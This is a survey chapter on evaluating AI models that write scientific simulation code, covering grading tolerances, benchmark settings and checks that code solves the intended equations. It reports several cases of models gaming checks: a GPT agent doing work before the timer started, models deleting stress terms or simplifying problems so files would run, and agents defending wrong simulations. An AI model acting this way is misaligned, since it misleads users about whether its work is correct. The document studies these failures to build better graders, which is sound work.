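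The number of missing helpers predicts difficulty poorly. The reference solution to another task, which simulates a material separating along an interface, uses 13 helpers. Claude Fable 5.1 solved that task in all five attempts at each tier, including the tier without helpers, but failed all five attempts at the plate task without helpers.

Success or failure on a component task also doesn't always predict the result on the full problem. GPT-6 Astra solved the plate problem without helpers in three of five attempts but never solved the shape-function task. The tests may explain this, since the plate test compares the results of the complete analysis, while the shape-function task requires the functions and their first and second derivatives.

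### Library versions

A prompt can name the exact library versions that the code will run with or leave them open. Versions matter because an update can make a function return a different type of data or stop accepting an input. Hu and colleagues did not test whether naming versions in the prompt helps, but their grading suggests how often versions affect the result. They ran each solution with libraries from 2024 and with current ones, and accepted it if it passed in either environment. For each of the four models they checked, seven to nine more of the 287 subproblems passed than with the 2024 libraries alone.

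Naming the library versions would have prevented few of these failures. Six or seven per model occurred because the older environment lacked a plotting library that one problem loads at the start, so every solution to that problem crashed. Only one or two per model came from a real incompatibility, in which SciPy produced unusually high-precision numbers that the older NumPy could not process. A model told the versions could have written code to convert the numbers first.

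The reference solutions depend on software versions too. For five subproblems, identical reference code gave different values in a newer environment. After Hu and colleagues updated the stored answers, all four models they compared before and after the corrections went from failing to passing on four of those five. The effect is much smaller than that of background or helpers, but naming the versions takes only one line. Doing so probably matters more for specialised packages whose functions change more often than NumPy's.

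### Matching the setting to the question

The best setting depends on who will use the model and what they will give it. A physicist who has already derived the equations needs a test that supplies the background, since the question is whether the model can implement them. A group with its own well-tested code needs a test that supplies such functions, as T1 does. Developers looking for where a model goes wrong learn most when it is given reference code for the earlier steps, because each failure can then be traced to one step. Someone who wants to hand over the whole job needs a test that supplies no background or helper functions and makes the model build on its own code from earlier steps.

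Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that publishes its own SciCode results, runs the original benchmark with background. It acknowledges that this isn't the standard setup, but says that including background gives small models a better chance and puts more weight on following scientific instructions. Its highest score is 26.2% of main problems, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. For measuring progress, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 12.3% is therefore a closer comparison than the 4.6% from 2024.

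Tian and colleagues consider giving the model its own earlier code and no background the closest setting to how scientists use language models. Few people do write out the theory before asking for a program. Withholding background also keeps the benchmark useful for comparing strong models. With background, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.2% of the main problems on the corrected version, which leaves little room for a better model to improve on that score.

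The main objection to withholding background is that the score then mixes knowledge with coding skill. One model may code very well but use k when it should use 2k, while another halves a time step twice. Both errors lower the score equally, but the user can fix the first by adding a sentence to the prompt, while the second requires someone to test the code. Withholding theory is also not always realistic. Specialists often have the relevant paper open and can paste in the equations, so a test without background better represents people working outside their own field.

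The objection is a good reason to report both settings, but not to drop the harder one. Someone who plans to delegate both the science and the coding needs to know how often the model gets both right, regardless of which part causes the failures. The task itself should still state any convention needed to match the reference, such as the base of a logarithm, so that removing the background removes only theory.

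SciCode's prompt also offers an easy way to separate the two abilities. The model has to write its own background as a comment before the code, so an expert can read that comment when a solution fails. The first error was in the science if the comment contains the wrong formula, and in the coding if the formula is right but the program doesn't follow it.

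## Grading by running the code

Reading a model's code takes an expert's time, so most benchmarks leave the grading to software. *PDEAgent-Bench* graded 1,468 programs from each of eight AI systems this way, and generating the programs cost only about $505 in model fees. The grading software has to run code that nobody has checked, turn the output into numbers it can compare, and apply a rule for how much error to allow.

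### From submission to verdict

An automatic grader first places the submitted program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can access. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, each program has its own working directory and cannot use the internet. The grader calls a function with a prescribed name, passes it the problem as structured data, and stops it if it runs for more than 300 seconds.

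The program may use any mesh and method, but it must write its answer at prescribed points, such as a 100-by-100 grid, to a file with a prescribed name and layout. The grader doesn't interpolate or reshape anything, so a correct solution on a 99-by-99 grid fails. If the layout is right, the grader compares the numbers with a reference that the model never sees.

A program that swaps x and y on a square grid passes the layout check because its output array still has the right shape. The mistake can be detected only by comparing the output with the reference, and even that wouldn't work for the developers' four published worked examples, because all four solutions stay the same when x and y are swapped.

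The choice of inputs also matters, because a program may work only on the example its author could see. In *GPUPhysBench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write 50 physics simulations for graphics processors (GPUs). They gave the agents one set of inputs for development, then graded the programs on that set and on a hidden one with different starting conditions and sometimes different obstacles. No program passed on one set and failed on the other in the main evaluation, and only one did in the repeat runs, so the hidden inputs served mostly as a safeguard.

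### How close is close enough

The usual rule accepts a submitted number a, given a reference b, if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|,

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol is a relative one. NumPy's allclose function applies this rule, with defaults of 10⁻⁸ for atol and 10⁻⁵ for rtol.

The absolute tolerance handles reference values at or near zero. The exact temperature at the end of the rod is zero, but a computer evaluates sin(π) as about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A purely relative test would reject that number, because any fraction of zero is zero. But an absolute tolerance can be far too loose. If the correct answer is a length of 5 nanometres and the program works in metres, NumPy's default absolute tolerance accepts an answer of zero.

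The heated rod shows how the relative part works. With DΔt/Δx² fixed at 0.1, each time step of the standard explicit scheme multiplies the height of the hump by

1 − 0.4 sin²(πΔx/2).

For Δx = 0.1 this factor is 0.99021, and a hundred steps reduce the mid-point value to 0.3739, compared with the exact value of 0.3727. The table shows the results for finer grids.

| Δx | Δt | Steps | Mid-point at t = 1 | Error |
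|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.3739 | 0.33% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 400 | 0.3730 | 0.08% |
| 0.025 | 0.000625 | 1,600 | 0.3728 | 0.02% |

With a relative tolerance of 0.001 and no absolute tolerance, the answer may differ from the reference by up to 0.00037. The same program fails with Δx = 0.1, where it is off by 0.0012, and passes with Δx = 0.05, where it is off by 0.0003, although neither run contains a mistake. To meet NumPy's default relative tolerance, the program would need about 180 intervals and nearly 33,000 steps.

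The time step also affects the result. With Δx = 0.1 and the largest stable step, 0.05, the scheme gives 0.3665, which is 1.7% too low. A problem-writer who leaves the grid and time step open must therefore state the required accuracy or set a tolerance that covers reasonable choices.

The errors in the table fall about fourfold each time Δx halves. This matches the second-order convergence that theory predicts for this scheme, in which the error is proportional to Δx². Checking for this convergence is a better test than a single comparison. If someone mistypes D as 0.101, the answer at Δx = 0.1 is 0.66% too low, so a tolerance of 1% accepts it. At Δx = 0.05 the error grows to 0.90%, and on ever finer grids it settles near 0.98% instead of shrinking to zero. A grader that ran the program at several resolutions would expose the mistake, but the program would have to accept the resolution as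 an input.

### What to compare the answer with

An exact solution is the best reference where one exists, because it has no numerical error. The task's author only has to make sure that the formula answers the problem as set. A manufactured solution offers the same precision on complicated shapes, as long as the model can't guess it. In all four worked examples from *PDEAgent-Bench*, the boundary condition given to the model is the formula for the manufactured solution, such as sin(2πx) sin(2πy), so the model has little need to guess.

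The programs in those four examples did solve the equations, but a grader that checks only output couldn't have distinguished them from programs that just evaluated the formula. In the example with sin(2πx) sin(2πy), the developers could have avoided the problem by writing the boundary value as zero, because the formula is zero on every edge of the square.

When there is no formula, a finer numerical run can serve as the reference. The rod gives 0.3739, 0.3730 and 0.3728 on successively finer grids, so the gap shrinks from 0.0009 to 0.0002, or by a factor of about four. For a second-order method, subtracting a third of the last gap from the last value gives a better estimate, here 0.3727. *PDEAgent-Bench* reports a similar check on its 109 problems without a formula. The typical gap fell from 0.049% at one refinement to 0.011% at the next, and no problem's later gap was more than 45% of its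 earlier one.

Convergence alone doesn't make a reference right, though. The program with the mistyped D converges just as neatly, to 0.3690.

Error in a numerical reference also uses up part of the tolerance. In one fluid task, Sun and colleagues found that two correct programs differed from the reference by 56% and 60% of the tolerance. Most of that difference came from the reference, whose pressure calculation stopped at the loose accuracy set in the task. Against a more accurate reference, the differences fell to 18% and 29%.

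Published results can also serve as references. Besides the Ising transition, Tian and colleagues used known results for electron waves in layered materials and for the jittering of a particle in a laser trap. But such results often describe ideal conditions. Onsager's transition temperature is for an infinite grid, and on a small grid the transition is gradual and occurs at a somewhat different temperature. The tolerance has to allow for that difference, so small errors in the code can go undetected.

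The grader can check some answers without a reference solution. Several GPU tasks end in a large system of linear equations, Ax = b, so the grader can substitute the returned x and compute the residual, b − Ax. In one task on a grid of 256 points in each direction, the residual must be less than a millionth of the size of b. This is a very reliable check on the algebra, but it doesn't test whether A and b describe the right physics.

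### Checking the tolerance itself

Authors can test a tolerance before relying on it by running programs they know to be right or wrong. Sun and colleagues rebuilt their 50 reference programs with a compiler setting that changes the rounding of nearly every calculation, and all 50 still passed. In the 45 tasks that compare outputs with a reference, the largest difference was 18% of the tolerance.

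They then planted 36 bugs, such as a missing term or a flipped sign, with four in each of nine tasks. All 36 programs failed, 26 of them with errors more than a hundred times the tolerance. A few came much closer to passing. The error from giving gravity the wrong sign exceeded the tolerance by a factor of only 1.7, because the test covers a single time step, in which gravity hardly changes the velocities. The error from stopping a pressure calculation too early exceeded the tolerance by 7% on the public inputs and by a factor of 3.4 on the hidden ones.

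The choice of which quantity to compare matters as much as the tolerance. Sun and colleagues compare how far particles have moved rather than where they end up. If a particle starts at position 100 and should move by 0.001 but doesn't move, the error is only 0.001% in its position but 100% in its movement.

The compiler test works well here because the prompts prescribe the discretisation, so correct programs should differ mainly in rounding. It would be of little use for the rod problem, where the choice of grid affects the results far more than rounding. An open problem like that would require correct programs that use different grids and methods.

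### Random simulations

Many simulations use random numbers, so two correct programs normally give different answers. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes each program repeatable but doesn't make them agree. For example, one Ising program may visit the magnets row by row and another in random order. Because they use the same random numbers for different purposes, their grids soon look completely different, although their long-run averages agree.

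A fair test compares those averages and sets the tolerance by how much they are expected to vary. If independent readings have a standard deviation σ, the mean of N of them has a standard error of σ/√N. For example, with a σ of 0.5 and 10,000 readings, the standard error is 0.005, and a tolerance of three standard errors (0.015) would reject a correct program about three times in a thousand. With only 100 readings, the same tolerance would reject about three-quarters of correct runs. Successive readings in a simulation are usually correlated, so the program needs more of them than this formula suggests.

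Hu and colleagues made this change to a SciCode problem that simulates the two electrons of a helium atom. The original test depended on one particular random sequence. The new one requires the mean energy to be within 0.05 hartree, the usual atomic unit of energy, of the atom's lowest energy. This fixes the false rejections, but the tolerance is wide for this problem. The true energy is about −2.904 hartree, and the Hartree–Fock approximation, which includes only the average effect of each electron on the other, gives about −2.862, a difference of 0.042. A program could therefore leave out the detailed interaction that the method is meant to capture and still pass this check. A tolerance ten times smaller would require about a hundred times as many readings for the same false rejection rate.

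### Library versions

The SciCode results showed that a software update can change whether the same program passes a test. If the new version adds numbers in a different order, a correct solution may fail a strict test. One SciCode test had a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, which allows only a few rounding errors.

Hu and colleagues accept a program if it passes with either the old or the new libraries. This rule turned failures into passes on nearly the same problems for every model they checked, so it doesn't appear to favour any of them. It is sensible for a benchmark, but a scientist who has only one set of libraries could still find that an accepted program crashes.

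Another solution is to package the libraries with the benchmark. *PDEAgent-Bench* does this and ends each prompt with a guide to the installed library's syntax. However, it identifies its Firedrake package only as the "latest" of the 2025 releases, so anyone who repeats the test may download a different version.

### Thresholds in *PDEAgent-Bench*

*PDEAgent-Bench* compares whole solutions, not single numbers. Its measure is the relative L² error,

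e(u) = ‖u − u_ref‖ / ‖u_ref‖,

where u is the submitted solution, u_ref is the reference, and ‖·‖ means squaring the values at all the grid points, adding them up and taking the square root. In the rod problem, every point is too high by the same 0.33%, so the relative L² error is 0.33% as well.

The developers also ran a solver of their own on each problem to find out what error and runtime to expect. If this baseline has an error e_base and takes a time t_base, a submission must satisfy

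e(u) ≤ max(10 e_base, 10⁻⁶) and t ≤ 3 t_base.

The minimum error limit of 10⁻⁶ applies to 155 of the 645 problems, where the baseline is so accurate that ten times its error would be unreasonably strict. The grader first checks that the program runs and produces valid output, then checks its accuracy, and then its runtime. The program must pass every check to solve the problem.

The typical accuracy limit is 0.23%, and 95% of the limits are below 0.5%. A limit tied to a baseline adapts to the difficulty of the problem, but it also depends on how carefully the developers ran the baseline, and it doesn't take into account how much accuracy the user needs. If the baseline for the rod used Δx = 0.05, the limit would be 0.8% and all three grids in the table would pass. With Δx = 0.01, the limit would be 0.03% and only the finest grid would pass.

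The loosest limit is 49%, for a problem where the baseline and the finer run differ by 4.9%. The developers describe such cases as rare, but their figures are inconsistent. One summary lists the largest baseline error for any manufactured solution as 0.47%, while another lists 2.8% for Burgers' equation, where all 43 problems have manufactured solutions.

Four programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro show how the limits work in practice.

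| Problem | Error | Error limit | Runtime | Time limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves in a disc | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 s | 21.1 s | Pass |
| Flow and diffusion in a square | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 s | 31.2 s | Inaccurate |
| Elastic quarter disc | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 s | 4.8 s | Too slow |
| Waves in a square with a hole | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 s | 28.1 s | Inaccurate |

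The two inaccurate programs narrowly exceeded the error limit and used less than a tenth of the time available. The slow program was more than three times as accurate as the baseline. The prompt mentions limits on error and runtime but doesn't give their values. A scientist who knew the values would probably have used a finer mesh in the two inaccurate programs and a coarser one in the slow program. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether a model can guess how accurate its program needs to be.

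### Single-pass results

The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt, without running its code.

| Model | DOLFINx | Firedrake | deal.II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1 | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 47.8 | 45.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.4 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Results vary widely between equations. On DOLFINx, Gemini solved 77.2% of the problems with the biharmonic equation, which describes bending plates, but only 21.3% of those with the Stokes equations for slow, viscous flow. GPT-5.4 solved the most Stokes problems, at 34.4%. Stokes problems require compatible approximations for velocity and pressure, because an incompatible pair can spoil the solution.

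For most models, the most common failure was code that didn't run or gave invalid output. Nearly all of DeepSeek's failures were of this kind. The stronger models failed more problems at the later stages. On Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini's programs ran but were too inaccurate, a larger share than passed.

Gemini scored 32.3% on deal.II, and another 35.1% of its programs were accurate but too slow. Without the time limit, its score would have been 67.4%, and Opus 4.7's would have risen from 28.1% to 52.4%. The developers take the low scores as a sign that models struggle to move from Python libraries to C++. For these two models, much of the difficulty was in making the C++ fast enough rather than accurate enough.

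Unfamiliar library code explains only a little of the rest. When the developers gave Gemini a program skeleton that handled routine setup and output, its scores rose by two to four percentage points. Gemini still had to choose the mesh, write the equations in finite-element form and configure the solver.

The developers also tested whether their conclusions depended on the limits. They varied the accuracy limit from 2 to 100 times the baseline error, and Gemini stayed ahead of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 at every setting. Changing the time limit from one to five times the baseline runtime moved each model's score by at most four points. This is good evidence that the ranking of these three models on DOLFINx doesn't depend on the exact limits. But they didn't repeat the analysis for deal.II, where the time limit decided more than a third of Gemini's results.

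### Speed and computing cost

Sun and colleagues report speed separately from correctness, so readers can tell slow programs from wrong ones. Their agents had 30 or 60 minutes per task and could compile and test their code. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 50 tasks. But Opus 5 reached at least 90% of the speed of reference code optimised by human experts on only 22% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 16%. No program in the main evaluation was more than 5% faster than the reference.

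Based on the speeds that Sun and colleagues list for each task, a pass-or-fail time limit of three times the reference runtime would have failed nine of Opus 5's programs and 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The models' scores would have dropped from 100% to 82% and 60% respectively, although every program was correct. This limit would be harsher than the one in *PDEAgent-Bench*, because the reference here is expert-optimised code rather than an ordinary baseline.

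The slowest programs often used a poor algorithm. On one large linear system, Opus 5's program took about 20 times as long as the reference. Opus 5 had optimized each iteration, but the reference used multigrid, which corrects errors on several grid sizes and so needs far fewer iterations. GPT-5.6 Sol's program also used multigrid and took about four times as long as the reference.

To measure speed, Sun and colleagues run each program three times to warm up the hardware, then time one run. They repeat this in five fresh processes and keep the shortest time. Repeated timings of the same reference program typically vary by about 1%. In an early trial, a GPT agent built part of its solver while loading the input, before the timing began. The current version keeps the loading code fixed and requires all the calculation to happen during the timed period.

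Runtimes depend on the machine, so some researchers count operations instead. In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) counted the main arithmetic operations in 11 physics simulators. Models had to choose one setting at a time, such as the grid spacing, rather than write code. The setting had to be accurate enough without wasting computation. To measure efficiency, the researchers found a good setting by trying many values, then divided the number of operations it needed by the number the model's choice needed.

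In the rod example, a program with Δx = 0.1 updates nine interior points 100 times, for a total of 900 updates. With Δx = 0.05, it needs 7,600. If an error of 0.5% is acceptable, both settings succeed, but the finer one has an efficiency of only 0.12.

The models in *SimulCost* date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Their first guesses were accurate enough in 45% to 62% of tasks, and the successful guesses typically used two to six times as much computation as necessary. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, success rose to between 66% and 81%, but the attempts together usually used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as scanning through a list of settings. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that a model call a scanning program instead of searching by its own reasoning. However, when models supplied the starting point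 for such a search, their cautious guesses doubled the computation required.

Counting operations works well for comparing settings within one simulator, but it misses much of what makes one program faster than another. In one GPU task, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both wrote programs that transfer particle velocities to a grid. Opus 5's program added up the contributions of nearby particles in fast on-chip memory, while Gemini's wrote each contribution separately to the slower main memory. The two programs did essentially the same calculation, but Opus 5's ran about four times as fast.

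## Checking that running code solves the intended equations

A scientist with a new problem usually has no reference solution and may trust a program because it runs. Suppose the code for the heated rod insulates the ends instead of holding them at zero. Heat can no longer escape, so the hump spreads towards the average temperature of 0.637. The program finishes without a warning and gives 0.645 at the mid-point at t = 1, where the correct value is 0.373. This is a silent physics error, a fault that lets a simulation run and look plausible while it solves the wrong problem.

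### Which checks expose a wrong boundary

A clean exit only shows that the computer could carry out every instruction. A convergence message only shows that the solver solved the equations in the program, which here are valid equations for an insulated rod. Refining the grid wouldn't reveal the mistake either, as with the mistyped D earlier. A plot would show a smooth, symmetrical profile that evens out with time, as most people expect of heat. The wrong program also conserves heat, which might reassure a reviewer, but the rod should lose about 63% of its heat by t = 1.

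In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) took a correct program that calculates the electric field around an electrode in heart tissue and made five versions of it, each with a one-line bug. One bug left the top boundary insulating instead of grounded, which changed the main result, an electrical impedance, by only about 0.2%. All five versions converged on finer grids, so a standard convergence study would not have revealed any of the bugs.

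To catch an error like this, a tester has to compare the output with the problem statement or with an independent solution. For the rod, the tester only needs to print the temperature at the ends, which is 0.628 at t = 1 but should be zero. A manufactured solution can also reveal the error if it satisfies the intended boundary condition but not the insulated one. The insulated program can't reproduce x(1 − x)e^(−t), because that function slopes at both ends and so requires heat to flow through them. It would reproduce x²(1 − x)²e^(−t), which is both zero and flat at the ends and therefore satisfies both boundary conditions.

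*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) applies three checks to the solvers it uses to train language models. The solvers must converge at the expected rate, reproduce manufactured solutions and, where possible, match published simulations. Either of the last two checks could catch the insulated rod.

Dovelos instead used a separate program that reads a specification of the problem, checks the boundary values against it, and calculates guaranteed bounds on the true answer. It caught all five bugs, two from their boundary values and three because the reported impedance lay outside the bounds. It also caught a program, written by a small Qwen model, that never solved the equation. The impedance from that program converged on finer grids but was wrong by a factor of 1.5 million. The bounds apply only to steady problems with linear equations, so the checker couldn't verify the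 cooling rod.

### Reading the equations from an input file

Some simulation software makes it possible to check the equations without running a simulation. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for MOOSE, a framework for simulations that combine several kinds of physics. A MOOSE input file lists ready-made objects, each of which adds a known piece to the equations.

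MOOSE's finite elements work with an integrated version of the equation, the weak form. For the rod, one multiplies the heat equation by an arbitrary test function ψ, integrates along the rod, and moves one derivative from u to ψ. The result is

∫ψ u_t dx + ∫ψ_x D u_x dx − [ψ D u_x] = 0,

where the square bracket is the difference between its values at the two ends and represents heat flowing through them. The objects in the input file correspond to these pieces:

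| Object | What it contributes | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| TimeDerivative | ∫ψ u_t dx | The program solves for the steady state |
| MatDiffusion | ∫ψ_x D u_x dx | Heat doesn't spread |
| DirichletBC, one per end | u = 0 at that end | The end becomes insulated |

The last row follows from the weak form. Without a boundary object, the bracket drops out, which is equivalent to setting the heat flow to zero. If a model omits both boundary objects, its code therefore solves exactly the insulated-rod problem.

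Song and colleagues' verifier reads the file and records whether the simulation is steady or changes with time. It then looks up each kernel, MOOSE's name for an object that adds a term inside the material, in a table and records its variable, type of term and coefficient. It counts different kernels that do the same job, such as Diffusion and HeatConduction, as the same type of term, and lists any kernels missing from the table as unresolved. It also collects the boundary conditions, starting conditions and material properties.

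The benchmark, *MooseBench*, has 220 cases in seven families. Nearly half concern heat conduction, with 66 time-dependent cases and 36 steady ones. Thirty cases involve heat and fluid moving through porous material, and 20 more add mechanical deformation. The rest cover linear elasticity (28), plasticity (20) and phase-field models (20), which describe how a material's internal structure evolves. The prompts describe the geometry, conditions and material values in ordinary physical language, without mentioning MOOSE's objects.

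Each case has a reference input file, and the verifier extracts the intended equations from it the same way it does from the model's file. The table covers 762 of the 766 kernel terms in the reference files. But because the verifier uses the same table for both files, a mistake in the table could go unnoticed.

### Working out a fidelity score

The verifier turns the reference into a list of weighted checkpoints, such as "the left end has a fixed temperature". A time derivative has a weight of 4, the dominant term of an equation 3, the type of a boundary or starting condition 2, and a numerical value 1. The Intent Fidelity Score is the weight of the matched checkpoints divided by the total weight, so 1 means a complete match. Terms that don't belong in the equations also lower the score.

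A simplified version of the rod problem has six checkpoints worth 14 points in total: the time derivative (4), the diffusion term (3), the value of D (1), the type of condition at each end (2 + 2) and the type of starting condition (2). Code that insulates both ends fails the two checkpoints for the end conditions and scores 10/14, or 0.71. The table compares this mistake with two others.

| Version of the rod | Weight lost | Score | Mid-point at t = 1 |
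|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1.00 | 0.373 |
| Both ends insulated | 4 | 0.71 | 0.645 |
| One end insulated | 2 | 0.86 | 0.508 |
| D = 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.906 |

Song and colleagues count a file as faithful if it scores at least 0.85. In this example, two of the three wrong files would pass, and the one with the largest numerical error would score the highest of them. The score measures how far the equations depart from the intended ones, which can be a poor guide to the error in the answer. Coefficients also have a tolerance of 10%, so D = 0.109 would not reduce the score, although it lowers the mid-point to 0.341.

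Song and colleagues found the same weakness in real output. Of 766 imperfect first drafts, 12.5% had only coefficient or material errors, and these drafts averaged 0.94 on the first score. The researchers therefore added a second score for coefficients and material properties, which applies only where the two files contain comparable values.

### What happens when models repair their files

Boundary conditions were the most common source of error in first drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash got at least one wrong or left it out in 56% to 66% of cases. Some errors fundamentally changed the simulation. One prompt specified time-dependent heat conduction in a steel rod, but the generated file had no time derivative, so the simulation reached its final state in a single step.

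Song and colleagues then compared two ways of repairing the files. When execution alone guided the repair, 39% to 40% of all cases ran but scored below 0.85. For GPT-5.4, 82.3% of cases ran and 40.0% ran with a low score, so nearly half of its running simulations were unfaithful. In the second method, the model first wrote down the equations it inferred from the request, and the verifier then reported where the file departed from them. This feedback reduced the share of running but unfaithful cases to between 28% and 31%.

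A model that only has to make a file run can do so by deleting whatever causes the error. In one elasticity case, the first draft referred to a material property that the file never defined. The repair removed the terms for stress, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In another test, Song and colleagues asked for a file that would run, even if it simplified the problem. The original problem was heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional piece of steel, and the model returned a one-dimensional problem with heat alone.

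More files also ran after feedback on the equations. When DeepSeek V4 Flash could consult the official documentation, 74.1% of cases ran after execution-only repair and 87.3% after feedback on the equations. The share that both ran and scored at least 0.85 rose from 35.9% to 58.6%. Some of the gain may come from an extra attempt, since the execution-only method had one round of repair and the other had up to two.

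The feedback is also reliable only if the model writes down the right equations. If it misreads the request and assumes insulated ends, the verifier will approve a file with insulated ends. In newer experiments, Song and colleagues found that feedback based on the model's own reading did worse than having the model check its own work. It did better once they corrected the errors in that reading. A scientist who uses this method should therefore review the list of equations before the model writes the file, which is much quicker than reading the whole file.

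### How far the MooseBench results reach

The score does not measure mesh quality, solver convergence or discretisation error. A file with the correct terms can still score 1 even if its mesh is far too coarse. A numerical comparison of the kind described in the previous section would detect this problem, so the two methods complement each other.

In the audit, a file counts as running if it finishes normally, if the solver starts before the first error, or if no error appears within two seconds, so some of these simulations might crash later. Song and colleagues also counted the first drafts that departed from the reference in any way, regardless of score. The loose definition of "running" matters less than it seems, because for three models, 41% to 60% of the files that ran had such departures, as did 39% to 56% of those that ran to completion. The newer GPT-6 Sol had them in 68% of its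 running files, so better models had not removed the problem.

Most of the violations also changed the results. In a subset of 98 cases, 56 of the 63 comparable files with a violation gave results more than 1% away from the reference. So did six of the 48 files that satisfied every check. Checking the equations is therefore a good way to find wrong simulations, but a simulation can pass every check and still be wrong.

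The method also needs software whose input maps onto equations. Small trials with FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy worked because their users write the equations' terms more or less explicitly. deal.II meets this requirement only partly, and OpenFOAM, a package for fluid flow, does not expose its equations in this form. An ordinary Python script that updates the rod's temperature in a loop has no labelled terms, so a person or a model has to work out the equations from the arithmetic.

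### Recovering the physics from ordinary code

*Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can check that running code solves the intended equations. It uses 32 short Python solvers, eight each for the heat equation, the wave equation, Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Each solver has a corrupted copy that still runs but contains a small defect, such as a flipped sign or a spurious term.

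In one task, eight open-weight models were given a system's code, equations, text description and numerical output, and had to say whether all four agreed and, if not, which one was wrong. They reported a disagreement in 63% of the sets with corrupted code, but also in 47% of the sets where everything agreed. They detected the problem most often, in 88% of sets, when the output came from the corrupted solver. That output often contained obvious signs of trouble, such as values that grew without limit. The error in the insulated rod example gives no such sign, so it would probably be harder to spot.

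The models also relied on names in the code. Replacing informative variable and function names with meaningless ones lowered the rate at which the models identified the faulty item by four percentage points. The drop was 6.4 points when the error was in the equations, which the renaming did not change.

A separate experiment tested whether running the code changes a model's verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged each solver by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, such as modifying and running the solver or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict. With high thinking, Gemini 3.7 was 93% accurate from reading alone, and the actions added 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 without thinking gained 9.3 points overall, but when Berman and colleagues replaced the comments with misleading ones from a different kind of solver, it accepted only 25% of the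 valid programs even after running them.

Models sometimes rejected a faulty solver for the wrong reasons. In 31% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 with thinking correctly rejected a solver, its explanation missed every real defect. In one case, Gemini 2.5 without thinking attributed invalid numbers in a Burgers solver's output to the shock speed calculation, which was correct, and missed a flipped sign elsewhere. A user who followed this advice would have changed correct code. Gemini 3.7 identified at least one real defect every time it correctly rejected a solver.

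Gemini 3.7 could still choose the wrong test. It marked one corrupted wave solver as valid because the saved values matched the test's expected values within a tolerance. It had overlooked a spurious force in the code, and its test checked for behaviour that the faulty program had produced. More discussion may not correct such a mistake. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defend a wrong simulation with sophisticated, internally consistent arguments and respond to further prompting only with more justification.

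### Grading by physical laws

When there is no reference solution, a grader can check whether the output obeys known laws. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets 168 tasks, such as simulating falling cloth, splashing water and colliding balls, based on 61 computer-graphics papers. The agent receives a fixed scene and must write the solver without an existing physics engine. The solver must save quantities such as positions, velocities and forces at each time step.

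Each task usually has three to five physical rules, such as that mass is conserved or that objects don't pass through each other. The agent is told which quantities to save but not which rules the grader will check. For each rule, a program measures how much the simulation violates it over its whole length and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The average of these scores is the physical plausibility score. A vision-language model scores 20 frames of the video for how well they show the intended event, and the final score is the average of the visual and physical scores.

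One of GPT-5.6 Sol's solvers simulated a chain of billiard balls. The balls did not overlap and the forces between them cancelled correctly, so those two rules each scored 1. Positions and velocities were slightly inconsistent, so that rule scored about 0.95. The change in total momentum didn't match the recorded external forces, and that rule scored 0. The physical score was the average of the four, about 74%, while the visual score was 99.5%. Because the grader relies on quantities that the solver reports, the momentum mismatch may be a fault in the motion or only in the force record.

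A solution in which almost nothing happens can also satisfy physical laws. In a task where moving air should spin a turbine, GPT-5.6 Sol's solution received a perfect physical score even though the turbine barely moved, because all the forces and torques were close to zero. The visual check penalised the missing motion. Similarly, the solution with the insulated rod conserves heat perfectly but solves the wrong problem. The rules would catch this error only if they included the condition at the ends.

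GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, 48.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 46.7%. The other five models scored between 17.1% and 29.3%. A solver that produces no valid output scores zero, so these averages reflect both failures to run and poor physics. GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid output in 82% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 79%, and each averaged about 59% on the tasks where it did.

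## Grading by reading the code

The automatic checks described so far require someone to decide in advance what a correct program must produce. That works poorly when a question has many acceptable answers. In the 2023 problem about an extra planet between Jupiter and Neptune, for example, a solver may scan a range of positions for the planet and define a stable orbit in several ways. A grader has to read the code to see which choices the model made and whether they are reasonable.

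Tests also miss qualities that matter to people who later use the program. Code can produce the right number using an outdated function, a solver that would take days on a larger problem, or a formula pasted in where the calculation should be.

### How two astrophysicists graded GPT-4

Ali-Dib and Menou read all 47 of GPT-4's solutions and marked each one in two ways. They began with the individual lines, asking whether the code was correct, whether the physics was correct, and whether the line was necessary and sufficient for solving the problem. Each "no" counted as an error of that type. These examples come from solutions that use the Dedalus package:

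| Error type | Line written by GPT-4 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | `problem.set_initial('u', u0)` | Dedalus has no such function |
| Physics | `problem.add_bc("right(u) = 1")` | The line fixes the value at the end, but the problem asks for outflow |
| Unnecessary | `problem.parameters['a'] = a` | The program never uses `a` |
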